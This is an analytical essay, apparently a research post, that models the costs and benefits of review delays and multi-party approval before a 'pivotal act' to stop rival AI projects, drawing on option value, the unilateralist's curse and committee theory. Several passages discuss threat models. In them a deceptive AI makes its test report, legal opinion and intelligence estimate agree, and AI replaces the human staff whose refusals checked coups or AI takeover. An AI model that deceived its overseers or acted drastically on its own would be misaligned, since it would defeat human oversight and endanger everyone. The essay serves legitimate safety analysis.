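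The remaining time is spent building trust, bargaining and getting consent. Posner notes that even when a court demands intelligence about a threat, the government withholds it for fear of leaks, and that rivalry between agencies makes this worse. Faster analysis doesn't solve that problem. A better memorandum wouldn't have removed Dulles's worry about the allies either, since they had their own reasons for not wanting a nuclear war on their territory. A foreign government that has to accept the destruction of its data centres will want something in return, and its ministers will need to persuade their own colleagues.

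Suppose that half of the seven months is labour and half is persuasion, and that AI does the labour ten times faster. The total falls to just under four months. With a four-month lead and the same spread of delays as before, the chance of finishing in time rises from 18 percent to a little over half. Even an infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below three and a half months. This even split is a guess, and if persuasion takes three-quarters of the time, AI helps much less.

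AI assistance could also shorten the lead. Catching up is mostly research and engineering, and if the rival's AI makes that work ten times faster, a four-month lead shrinks to about twelve days. The leader would then have almost no chance of deciding in time, because persuading ministers and allies would take as long as it does now. AI assistance helps the leader only if it speeds up the leader's decision more than it speeds up the rival's research.

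Another problem with relying on AI for the review is that the reviewers mainly need to find out whether they can trust the AI with something so drastic. If that same AI writes the test report, the legal opinion and the estimate of what rivals are doing, a deceptive one could make all three agree. A separate, weaker AI would be a safer reviewer, but it might miss what the stronger one was hiding.

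The analysts and lawyers whom AI replaces are also an informal check. They read the file, and if they notice something wrong, they can object, resign or tell a journalist. A president who dislikes a lawyer's advice now has to find another official willing to sign a different opinion. With AI lawyers, he could keep asking until he got the opinion he wanted.

### Acting alone and in secret

A developer that acts without asking anyone avoids all the delay from authorisation and consultation. Whether a developer would try this depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

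Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them. He reasons that the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values, and that an AI that takes instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values. If nobody then prevents others from building AGI, more and more people will control one that can improve itself. Herd compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma played once, where each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Whoever attacks first probably wins, by hiding while their AI grows more capable and develops new weapons. He thinks this is likely to end in disaster, which could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

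Herd nevertheless argued at first that the first AGI probably would not perform a pivotal act. If AI improves gradually, an early AGI would have to break into rivals' software and then watch the whole world for new projects. The attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not have the nerve. After discussing the post with readers, he added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups would probably attempt an act anyway, before AGI spread. He changed his prediction because he now expected frightened people to act rather than hesitate, not because of any technical development, and there is hardly any evidence about which they would do.

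One reader objected that if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because an attack that prevents all later ones is a pivotal act. Herd replied that such an act could succeed and still be bloody. He added that more ethical people would be slower to risk mass destruction, so the first to act would tend to be the least ethical.

Secrecy may not save enough time. The three remaining stages still take four months, and a single company's lead may be only two or three. To finish in time, the company would also have to cut its testing. A company acting in secret is therefore most likely to beat a rival when it knows least about what its AI will do.

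A common objection to a company carrying out a pivotal act is that every government would treat the company as an enemy. Police or soldiers could seize its offices as soon as anyone suspected what it was planning. If it did destroy the world's AI chips, governments would attack it, rebuild the factories and resume AI development, with more hostility than before. The company would need an AI that could hold off armies, and then it would more or less have to govern. That is much more than the single limited task people originally proposed. Defenders reply that some acts, such as a very effective persuasion campaign, might not provoke governments, but nobody seems to have described one in enough detail to assess.

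The objection is a good reason to expect a company's secret act to fail, unless its AI is far ahead of anything governments have. It is a weaker reason to expect that nobody will try, because a team that believes everyone will otherwise die may accept poor odds, and may also misjudge them. A government acting in secret has less to fear from its own police. Herd thinks governments are more likely than companies to act, but that the risk of nuclear escalation is greater when they do.

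Until now, a secret plan of this size has also needed many people to keep quiet and follow orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could change that for someone who wants to take over a country. The people needed to seize power have been able to refuse, which has protected everyone else, but a small group no longer needs them if AI can do their work. The study is about seizing power rather than stopping dangerous AI, but the same mechanism applies to much of a pivotal act. A chief executive who wanted to disable rival data centres would today need dozens of engineers, any of whom could call the authorities. With capable AI, a handful might be enough. Foreign governments and chipmakers could still resist, because the plan never depended on their cooperation.

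A reader of the study added that replacing people in this way also makes it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. The same would be true of a secret pivotal act. The engineers who might have refused to take part are also the people most likely to notice if the AI were doing something else.

### Accountable and unaccountable actors

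Nobody can speed up every part of the delay, but an actor can refuse to wait for much of it. A government that wants to remain accountable can rehearse, collect information early, run its reviews in parallel and use AI for the drafting. It can't remove the time other people need to decide, because their right to refuse is what makes it accountable. A company that ignores its board and the law can act without waiting for approval, and it can also skip its own tests.

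Presidents fall between these cases. They answer to voters, but Posner's account of Libya suggests that they can overcome legal objections quickly. A government that controlled all the American laboratories would also probably have a longer lead than any one company. If anyone could complete a pivotal act in time while remaining even partly accountable, it would probably be a head of government willing to act before the allies had agreed.

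The premise that nobody can remove the delay is therefore much closer to true for accountable actors than for unaccountable ones. This weakens the case for treating slow institutions as a safeguard. If Herd is right that scrupulous people hold back longest, the delay will mainly stop developers who would have listened to an objection.

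## The value of waiting before an irreversible act

Even if delay mainly restrains developers who would listen to an objection, those developers still need a reason to wait for one. Nobody can undo a pivotal act that goes wrong or be sure beforehand how it will turn out, and a few months of checking may reveal something that changes the decision. In the 1970s, economists developed a method for calculating the value of that chance to learn. Their method supports the view that delay is a safeguard, but it also shows when waiting is a mistake.

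### Keeping a choice open

The early work was about land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered developing wild land. Planners who keep a forest this year can still clear it next year, but they can't get it back once they have cleared it. An analyst who compares only the average benefits of clearing and keeping misses this difference and will recommend clearing too often. Option value is what the planners gain by keeping the choice open until they know more.

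Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let θ stand for the facts that nobody knows yet, B(0, θ) for the later benefit if the land stays wild, and B(1, θ) for the later benefit if someone develops it. Planners who will learn θ before they choose can expect the average of the better outcomes. Planners who must choose without learning it get only the better of the two averages. The option value is the difference:

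OV = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The difference is never negative, because planners who learn the facts can always ignore them and do what they would have done anyway.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of planners who can wait one period to find out whether a forest is valuable before deciding whether to clear it. Clearing it after the wait is worth 140 in either case. Keeping it is worth 320 in total if it is valuable and 60 if it isn't, so they keep it in the first case and clear it in the second. On average, waiting is worth 232, more than either clearing the forest at once or promising to keep it for ever.

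This argument holds even for planners who care only about average outcomes and don't mind risk. It does require that they learn something by waiting, and Fisher and the OECD both point out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the uncertainty stays the same. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher also assume the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land.

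Waiting can resolve only some of the doubts about a pivotal act. In a few more months, engineers can run more trials and officials can find out how close rivals are. But nobody can find out by waiting how an AI behaves when it really can destroy the world's chips, or how governments respond to losing them. If the main doubts are of this kind, even a long and honest review will leave them unresolved.

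Leaving a forest standing also does no harm while planners decide. The OECD contrasts this with climate policy, where warming continues while governments study it and some of the damage may be permanent, so both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Anyone deciding on a pivotal act during the acute risk period has the same problem, so waiting is worthwhile only if the value of what they learn exceeds the danger of the delay.

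### A case with numbers

Suppose a pivotal act succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Success has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. Without the act, the world has a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so never acting has an expected value of 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6, so it is better than never acting.

Now suppose a review would show for certain whether the act would work. In 60 percent of cases the reviewers approve it, and the result is worth 1. In the other 40 percent they reject it, and the world still has its 0.3. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the option value is 0.12.

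The review takes m months, though, and something terrible may happen before it ends. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per month of a catastrophe while the decision is pending. The chance of getting through the whole review is (1 − h)^m, so waiting pays as long as

(1 − h)^m > 0.60 / 0.72 ≈ 0.83.

The table shows the longest review worth waiting for, in months.

| Hazard rate per month | Review catches every bad plan | Review catches half | Review catches none |
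|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 3% | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

A review that catches half the bad plans raises the value only to 0.66, which halves the delay it can justify. If the review catches none, or the proposal just sits in an inbox, the value stays at 0.60 and any delay is a loss, because the full hazard still applies.

These limits are close to the durations in the earlier time budget, where checking, authorisation and consultation took five months in sequence or two in parallel. At a hazard rate of 3 percent, a five-month review is barely worthwhile if it is perfect and not worthwhile if it catches only half the bad plans. Running the stages in parallel shortens the review to two months, which makes even the weaker review worthwhile. At 10 percent, two months is slightly too long even for a perfect review.

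The table leaves out the possibility that the lead runs out first. If the act then no longer works, only the 0.3 remains. If we ignore the hazard and assume that an immediate act would be in time, waiting for a perfect review has a value of 0.3 + 0.42P, where P is the chance that a reviewed act is also in time. This exceeds 0.6 only if P is above 71 percent. With a median delay of seven months, the earlier estimate of P was 82 percent for a 12-month lead and 40 percent for a six-month lead, so waiting is better with the longer lead but not with the shorter one. Cutting the median delay to four months raises P for the six-month lead to 75 percent, which is barely enough.

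The calculation slightly undervalues waiting because it counts some of the danger twice. If the reviewers reject the plan, the act doesn't happen, and the 0.3 already includes whatever might go wrong during the review. Applying the hazard only to plans that the reviewers approve lowers the required chance of survival from 0.83 to 0.80. The longest worthwhile perfect reviews are then 22, 7.3 and 2.1 months.

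The hazard rate also has to be consistent with the value of never acting. At a hazard of 3 percent a month, the chance of survival falls to 0.3 in about 40 months, so the example assumes that the danger ends around then for some other reason. At 10 percent a month, the danger would have to end in less than a year. Someone who expects a 10 percent hazard to continue for years therefore can't also value never acting at 0.3.

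Engineers may also be able to repair a bad plan, which is better than rejecting it. If they could repair half of the bad plans and reviewers rejected the rest, the value would rise to 0.86, and at 3 percent a month the review would be worth a delay of nearly a year. However, the example assumes that reviewers never block a plan that would have worked.

### Two meanings of "safer"

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objects to extra steps. Critch had called the shared route safer, and Bensinger replies that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. He gives the example of the US drug regulator, which banned tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The ban reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, procedures that slow an AI project until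 it no longer matters will stop that project from causing a disaster, but they won't prevent the disaster.

Bensinger favours slowing the whole field down now, but he objects to slowing one careful project while it is building and deploying its AGI. He expects careful projects to already be much slower than careless ones, and he expects some AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless somebody prevents it. An unnecessary step would then make the careful project either finish too late or skip safety work to make up the time.

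His view implies that reviews should be very short. Suppose "a few years" means a 95 percent chance of catastrophe within three years if nobody acts. The hazard rate then averages about 8 percent a month, and never acting is worth no more than 0.05. A perfect review would raise the value of the example act only from 0.60 to 0.62, so it would have to finish within about 12 days to be worth the delay.

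However, a constant hazard rate probably exaggerates the danger of the first few months. While the leader is ahead, its rivals by definition lack its capability, so the danger comes mainly from the leader's own AI, from theft and from war. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month during a four-month lead and 10 percent a month afterwards. In the original example, where never acting is worth 0.3, a perfect review then justifies a delay of a little over five months if the act still works once the rivals have caught up. If it doesn't, the review should end while the leader is still ahead. On these numbers, a four-month review adds little risk, but a seven-month review is far too long.

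Bensinger also makes an exception for steps that are crucial to making the AI safe, which covers most of the technical checking. He says that above all, a project must not itself destroy the world. His objection applies most strongly to legal and diplomatic approvals that take time away from the engineers, and is much weaker if the officials can work while the engineers are testing.

### How bad the alternative is

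Much of the disagreement about reviews comes from different beliefs about what happens if nobody acts. In the next table, the act still succeeds with probability 0.6 and the review is still perfect, but the value of never acting varies. The gain from the review is the improvement over the better of acting at once and never acting, before subtracting any loss from waiting.

| Value of never acting | Better choice without review | Value with review | Gain from review |
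|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Act | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Act | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | Act | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | Neither is better | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | Don't act | 0.96 | 0.06 |

If catastrophe is certain without the act, even a perfect review is worthless, because rejecting a bad plan doesn't prevent the catastrophe. The review is most valuable when acting and not acting look equally good, since new information is then most likely to change the choice. If the world will probably be fine without the act, the sensible default is to do nothing, and a review helps only by occasionally finding an act that would certainly work.

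The value of never acting also determines how risky an act a person should accept. Someone who puts that value at 0.05 should go ahead with an act that has a 10 percent chance of success if nothing better is available, but someone who puts it at 0.3 should refuse. One of Bensinger's opponents in the same discussion says that people who think doom very likely may favour acts that widen the range of outcomes, while slightly more optimistic people may be much less keen. He gives acts planned as pivotal a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution, whereas Bensinger thinks a large majority of humanity's hope lies in a pivotal act.

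Bensinger accepts the general point about risk but denies that it describes pivotal acts. He compares such an act to a specific key for a specific lock, rather than a desperate gamble, because a good outcome requires doing many particular things correctly. This fairly describes his hope, but the developer still has to judge whether it has the right key, and will usually be less than certain. If the wrong key can kill everyone, his comparison is a reason to check the key carefully.

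Research on option value suggests that these basic estimates may matter more than the gain from waiting. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica that found option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions like how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. The evidence is thin, and a small survey about water quality at an Iowa lake found, by contrast, that people put a high price on being able to decide a year later. But in the example here, lowering the act's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.25 makes never acting the better choice, and the estimates of people who have thought hard about AI differ by more than that.

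### Acting first and deliberating afterwards

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, proposes doing most of the deliberating after the act. He says he would welcome a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it, and he expects a committee to do it badly. But he also thinks it would be wrong for a small group to decide how the future goes. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place forever, and he sees no reason to trust any present company, government or nation with the same power.

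Soares answers that, as in MIRI's 2017 sketch, the group with the power should first end the acute risk period. Once the time pressure has gone, it should hand the lasting decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks this period of reflection could be quite short if AIs or human minds running as software did much of the thinking, and he doesn't want delay for its own sake.

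The waiting model supports this for the second decision. Once the hazard rate is close to zero, waiting adds almost no risk, so a review that catches even a few mistakes is worth having. But a review at that stage doesn't reduce the 40 percent chance that the first act ends in catastrophe. Nobody can deliberate after an act that has killed everyone, so the case for reviewing the first decision beforehand remains as strong as the hazard and the lead allow.

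Readers of Soares's post disagreed about how much time there would be for a political process instead. Bensinger expected perhaps one year, or at most five, between AI that matches top scientists and AI that far surpasses them. He thought most hopes for governance needed closer to fifty. Another commenter answered that arms control had been faster. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, while the New START treaty on nuclear weapons took about two years. Fifty years does seem much too pessimistic, but two years is still a long wait under this model. The world's chance of getting through it is 79 percent at a hazard rate of 1 percent a month and 48 percent at 3 percent a month, both below the 83 percent needed.

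Soares's plan also assumes that the time pressure goes away. Thomas Cederborg questions this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, using a scenario that grants the planners almost everything they could want. People who have improved their own intelligence build a limited AI, which turns them into software and gives them unlimited time, completely safe from rival projects. They can launch a second AI that will reorganise the world only if a majority of them agrees.

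The group has been improving itself in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of its members. The members who received the latest version discover that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude the changed members, so the changed members have a reason to push the group to launch the AI now, using a popular plan that nobody has examined properly. They are the cleverest people in the group and may be able to persuade the rest. Cederborg notes that one well-known plan for such an AI gave extra influence to people who enjoy hurting others, and that nobody noticed for years.

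Cederborg admits that the scenario is very specific. He includes the detail to show that at least one such path exists, and argues that there are many others. His second example is simpler and more convincing. Suppose ordinary people control the limited AI, and launching the second AI requires two-thirds of the votes in a referendum. A large majority supports a particular plan, but the minority that opposes it grows every year. The majority has a reason to launch before its share falls below two-thirds, even though no rival threatens anybody.

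A pivotal act could still gain time, since electoral politics works over years, while a rival laboratory might catch up in weeks. But small risks add up during a long period of reflection. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that some faction forced an early decision, the chance of it happening within twenty years would be 33 percent. Success would then be worth less than the full value of 1. If it were worth 0.8, acting at once would be worth 0.48, and a perfect review would raise that to 0.60. At a hazard rate of 3 percent a month, the longest worthwhile review would increase from six months to a little over seven. Doubts about what follows a successful act are therefore a reason to spend longer reviewing the act beforehand.

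### When a pause is worth most

A developer with only a few months to spare also has to choose when to use them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Waiting gives the surgeons time to improve, but the patient may die first. Launching a superintelligence differs from acting to stop rivals, but both are irreversible steps that become safer with time while people remain exposed to other dangers.

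In the simplest version, launching today carries a risk p₀ of killing everyone, and safety work reduces this risk at a steady rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one, because the AI cures diseases and ageing. The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if this comes out negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which correspond to 40 and 1,400 more years of life on average.

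Under the formula, long waits make sense only when safety work progresses neither very fast nor very slowly. With an initial risk of 40 percent, as in the earlier example, people should launch at once if safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, because waiting achieves too little. If it removes 10 percent a year, they should wait about seven years. The best wait falls to three and a half years at 50 percent and about 19 months at 90 percent, because the work is soon done.

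These waits are much longer than those in the earlier table because the background danger is much smaller. A death rate of 1/40 a year is about 0.2 percent a month. If the danger were 3 percent a month, the best wait with 50 percent yearly progress would fall from three and a half years to about two and a half months.

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI arrives. Before then, researchers can study only weaker AIs and theories about stronger ones. Once AGI exists, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The burst of progress hasn't been observed, but it seems reasonable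 that engineers learn more from testing the real thing.

One version of the model adds safety tests. The decision-makers start without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The tests can identify a terrible AI but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the expected result, because the decision-makers can launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. The best policy is therefore to let the test results determine the launch date rather than setting it in advance. This works only if those in charge are willing and able to change their decision when a test fails.

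Bostrom's results depend on counting only people who are alive now, for whom decades of waiting mean almost certain death. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, even a 97 percent risk of extinction is worth taking on this view, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is slightly better than 40 years. Anyone who also cares about future generations could accept a far longer delay. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone replying from the author's side said that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered. When another reader objected that it shouldn't guide society's decisions, the reply was that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, giving little weight to those in other countries. That may be true, but it doesn't make the 97 percent figure a good basis for risking everyone's life.

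The advice about when to pause depends less on this choice. If checking is most informative once the AI exists, a developer considering a pivotal act should also do most of its checking then, even though its lead is running out. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

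Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. Work may move to secret programmes or less careful countries, a military exemption may reduce public oversight, and officials may replace real safety work with paperwork. A pause may also never end, because people can decide on each launch date to wait a little longer. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant actor would have no competitors. Soares's group would be such an actor after a successful act, so it would need a way to end its deliberation as well as protection against ending it too soon.

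## What extra approvals catch and what they block

The calculations about waiting assumed a single reviewing body that never rejects a good plan. A real pivotal act would go before several bodies, and each could approve a disastrous plan or refuse one that would have saved everyone. The other half of the safeguard argument is that a mistake is less likely to get past several people than past one. How much less likely depends on how many of them must agree and whether their errors are independent.

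### The most optimistic actor decides

Suppose five developers could each carry out the same harmful act. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. If they judge independently and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever most overestimates its value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two English rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and one person’s release was enough for rabbits to spread across the country.

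In their model, each actor's estimate of an act is its true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N actors wrongly thinks a harmful act is good is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If an act's true value is −1 and actors' estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor mistakenly judges it beneficial 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four actors does so about half the time. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest one determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to be further above the true value as the number of actors grows.

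The curse may apply even to the developer that Yudkowsky has in mind, which is the only one with the capability. If only capable developers are counted, the chance of a mistake is 10 percent with one and rises to 41 percent as four rivals catch up. But Bostrom and his colleagues point out that some actors lack a capability because they judged the project to be a bad idea and stopped working towards it. A company may be the only one able to destroy the world's AI chips because everyone else who considered the plan dropped it. It would then already be the most optimistic member of a larger group.

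The model also assumes that the actors agree on what counts as good and that it doesn't matter who acts. Neither assumption fits a pivotal act very well. The American and Chinese governments could agree on every fact about a plan to shut down Chinese laboratories and still disagree about whether it was good. That disagreement, which the formula doesn't measure, is a further reason for the Chinese government to want a say.

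### Holding the optimist back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor becomes less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. Actors can start by sharing data and reasoning, since an actor who is optimistic about acting may have missed something. Sharing is awkward for a pivotal act, because the people with the relevant knowledge include the rivals whose projects the act would destroy.

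Actors who can't talk to each other can still demand a margin of safety. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than his own estimate, because if he wins, everyone else probably thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer can assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and act only if the plan looks very good. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only if the estimate is above 0.54 with two actors, or above 1 with four. If each of four actors has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that somebody acts from 34 percent to 4 percent. A beneficial act of the same size would still happen 98 percent of the time, because only one actor has to clear the threshold.

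That is a very favorable trade-off, but it depends on each actor knowing how many others there are and how large its own errors tend to be. No developer has a record of past pivotal acts from which to learn the size of its errors.

Under the last remedy, people keep their own opinions but defer in what they do. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If the five developers agreed that only the one with the tallest chief executive could decide, the 41 percent chance of a mistaken act would fall back to 10 percent. A majority vote would reduce it to 0.9 percent, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. If a vote is impossible, each can act on the result they would expect from one. Where laws or customs already prevent people from acting alone, Bostrom and colleagues suggest obeying them. National laws only move the problem from individuals to countries, though, because if each country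 decides for itself, the one with the most favorable view of the act will permit it.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions already handle much of this problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if other chemists wouldn't, because years of trials will follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories. A pivotal act also has no later trials to catch the optimist's mistake.

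A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the examples of the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and argues that a general rule of conformity would further slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle of conformity, though they suspect people remember the successful mavericks better than the failed ones.

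The examples don't transfer easily to a pivotal act. If handwashing hadn't saved Semmelweis's patients, doctors could have stopped doing it. Petrov's decision made an irreversible attack less likely, so his case supports letting individuals refuse more than letting them act. Some readers of the post replied that technology has become less forgiving of mistakes, and another answered that every age could have said the same. That answer may be right about technology in general, but it hardly applies to an act meant to change the world permanently.

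### One approval or several

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz study how organisations combine their members' mistakes. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any reviewer approves it, while in a hierarchy every reviewer must approve. If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The two differ only on projects the reviewers disagree about, so which is better depends on whether those projects are worth having.

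Suppose each reviewer passes 10 percent of harmful acts and 80 percent of good ones. Two reviewers will disagree about 18 percent of harmful acts and 32 percent of good ones. If harmful and good proposals are equally common and equally important, the disputed acts are worth doing on average, and one approval should be enough. But if a harmful act does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a good one does good, both reviewers should have to approve.

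Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. The chance of acceptance is

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The next table applies the formula to three reviewers who make their mistakes independently.

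| Rule | Harmful acts passed | Good acts passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 99% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

A majority of three stops more harmful acts than a single reviewer and blocks fewer good ones. Requiring unanimity stops nearly every harmful act but also blocks almost half the good ones, which is the first serious objection to adding approvals. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because when anyone can refuse, the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the act's value. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If five governments each had a veto and an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good act, at least one would block it 67 percent of the time.

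Moving from a majority to unanimity stops another 2.7 percent of harmful acts but blocks another 38 percent of good ones. This is worthwhile only if the total harm that bad proposals would do is more than 14 times the total good that good ones would do. Even when the harm is human extinction, this condition may not be met, because if the world is likely to end anyway without the act, a failed act makes things only somewhat worse.

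The table gives the expected value under each rule for the earlier example, in which the act succeeds with probability 0.6. These values ignore the danger and the lost lead while the reviewers work.

| Value of never acting | Act without review | Any one of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

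In the first row, requiring unanimity is worse than no review. A majority rule is best or nearly best in every row. Unanimity is better than majority rule only if the value of never acting is above about 0.96, or if most proposals are bad. If never acting is worth 0.9, for example, unanimity is better when fewer than about 39 percent of proposed acts would work.

The best reply to the objection about vetoes is therefore to add reviewers without giving each of them a veto. If three of five must approve, the committee passes 0.9 percent of harmful acts and 94 percent of good ones, which improves on two out of three in both respects. It may also be quicker than a unanimous committee, because members working at the same time can stop once three have approved instead of waiting for the slowest. But a government probably won't accept being outvoted on whether another country may destroy its data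 centres, even if it can accept being outvoted on whether an AI has passed its tests.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know that others will check the same plan. Sah and Stiglitz show that reviewers in a hierarchy should rationally set a lower standard than those in a polyarchy, because a project in a hierarchy must get past the other reviewers too. If each of three reviewers relaxed enough to pass 30 percent of harmful acts, a majority vote would pass 22 percent of them, more than twice as many as one careful reviewer working alone would pass.

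### What the intention does before anyone acts

All these calculations start when somebody proposes an act, but in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), Critch argued that planning such an act does damage long before that. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would then be reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, its members would know each other less well and start to distrust colleagues whose opinions sounded like those of outsiders. If it gained the power to act, it would feel pressure to use that power before its competitors could respond.

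One reason not to count a company's own staff as independent reviewers is that the people most likely to object would mostly have refused the job or left. Pressure could also make everyone's judgement worse. If it doubled each developer's chance of approving a harmful act from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of five developers would go ahead would rise from 41 to 67 percent.

Critch also expects rivals to find out about the plan, partly because employees change jobs. Rivals would learn that the company was prepared to break into their property and destroy their hardware, and they might fear for their physical safety if the attack went wrong. He thinks frightened rivals would take more risks and work less on safety, and that each would race to impose its own theory of how to make AI safe. If he is right, the plan shortens the company's lead and makes the world more dangerous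 even if the company never carries it out.

He does think that humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers planning this themselves. His account of how such a company would behave is a prediction, and he gives no example of one. He was relieved that the leading laboratories in 2022 did not seem to hold this philosophy, so their behavior couldn't be used to test his prediction.

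The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that a list of problems with acting alone doesn't show that acting together is better. He wrote that the choice should depend on which aim reduces the chance of extinction more. He thinks a single actor is several orders of magnitude more likely to manage a pivotal act than all the major governments acting together, even after allowing for how others react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still analysing the act without the intentions that lead up to it, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without first causing fear and panic elsewhere. Wentworth replied that he had already allowed for this.

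Wentworth is right that the comparison is what matters, but his "orders of magnitude" is also a guess. In the running example, suppose a company that plans to act alone manages it half the time, the act then works with probability 0.6, and otherwise the world keeps its 0.3 chance of a good outcome. The plan gives a 0.45 chance overall. Suppose also that an act requiring joint approval must first pass a two-out-of-three review, and that acts that pass work 98 percent of the time. The joint plan then matches the company's if it goes ahead in 22 percent of cases. If Critch is right about racing, and the company's intention to act alone reduces the 0.3 to 0.2, the joint plan matches it by going ahead in only 15 percent.

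If Wentworth is right, governments have less than a 1 percent chance of agreeing, and Critch's point about intentions is too small to change the answer. Someone who gives them a one-in-five chance should side with Critch only if the racing is about as harmful as he fears. Another reader of the post suggested that the choice is less all-or-nothing, because a project with more political ability needs less technical ability, and a realistic plan will need some of both.

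### Reviewers who rely on the same briefing

The 0.1 percent figure for unanimous approval holds only if the three reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same AI, or on one briefing that it wrote, a single error can mislead them all. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as more jurors with the same evidence are added, the chance that a majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the briefing on a harmful act is convincingly wrong 10 percent of the time, even a thousand reviewers who have only the briefing can't get their error rate below 10 percent.

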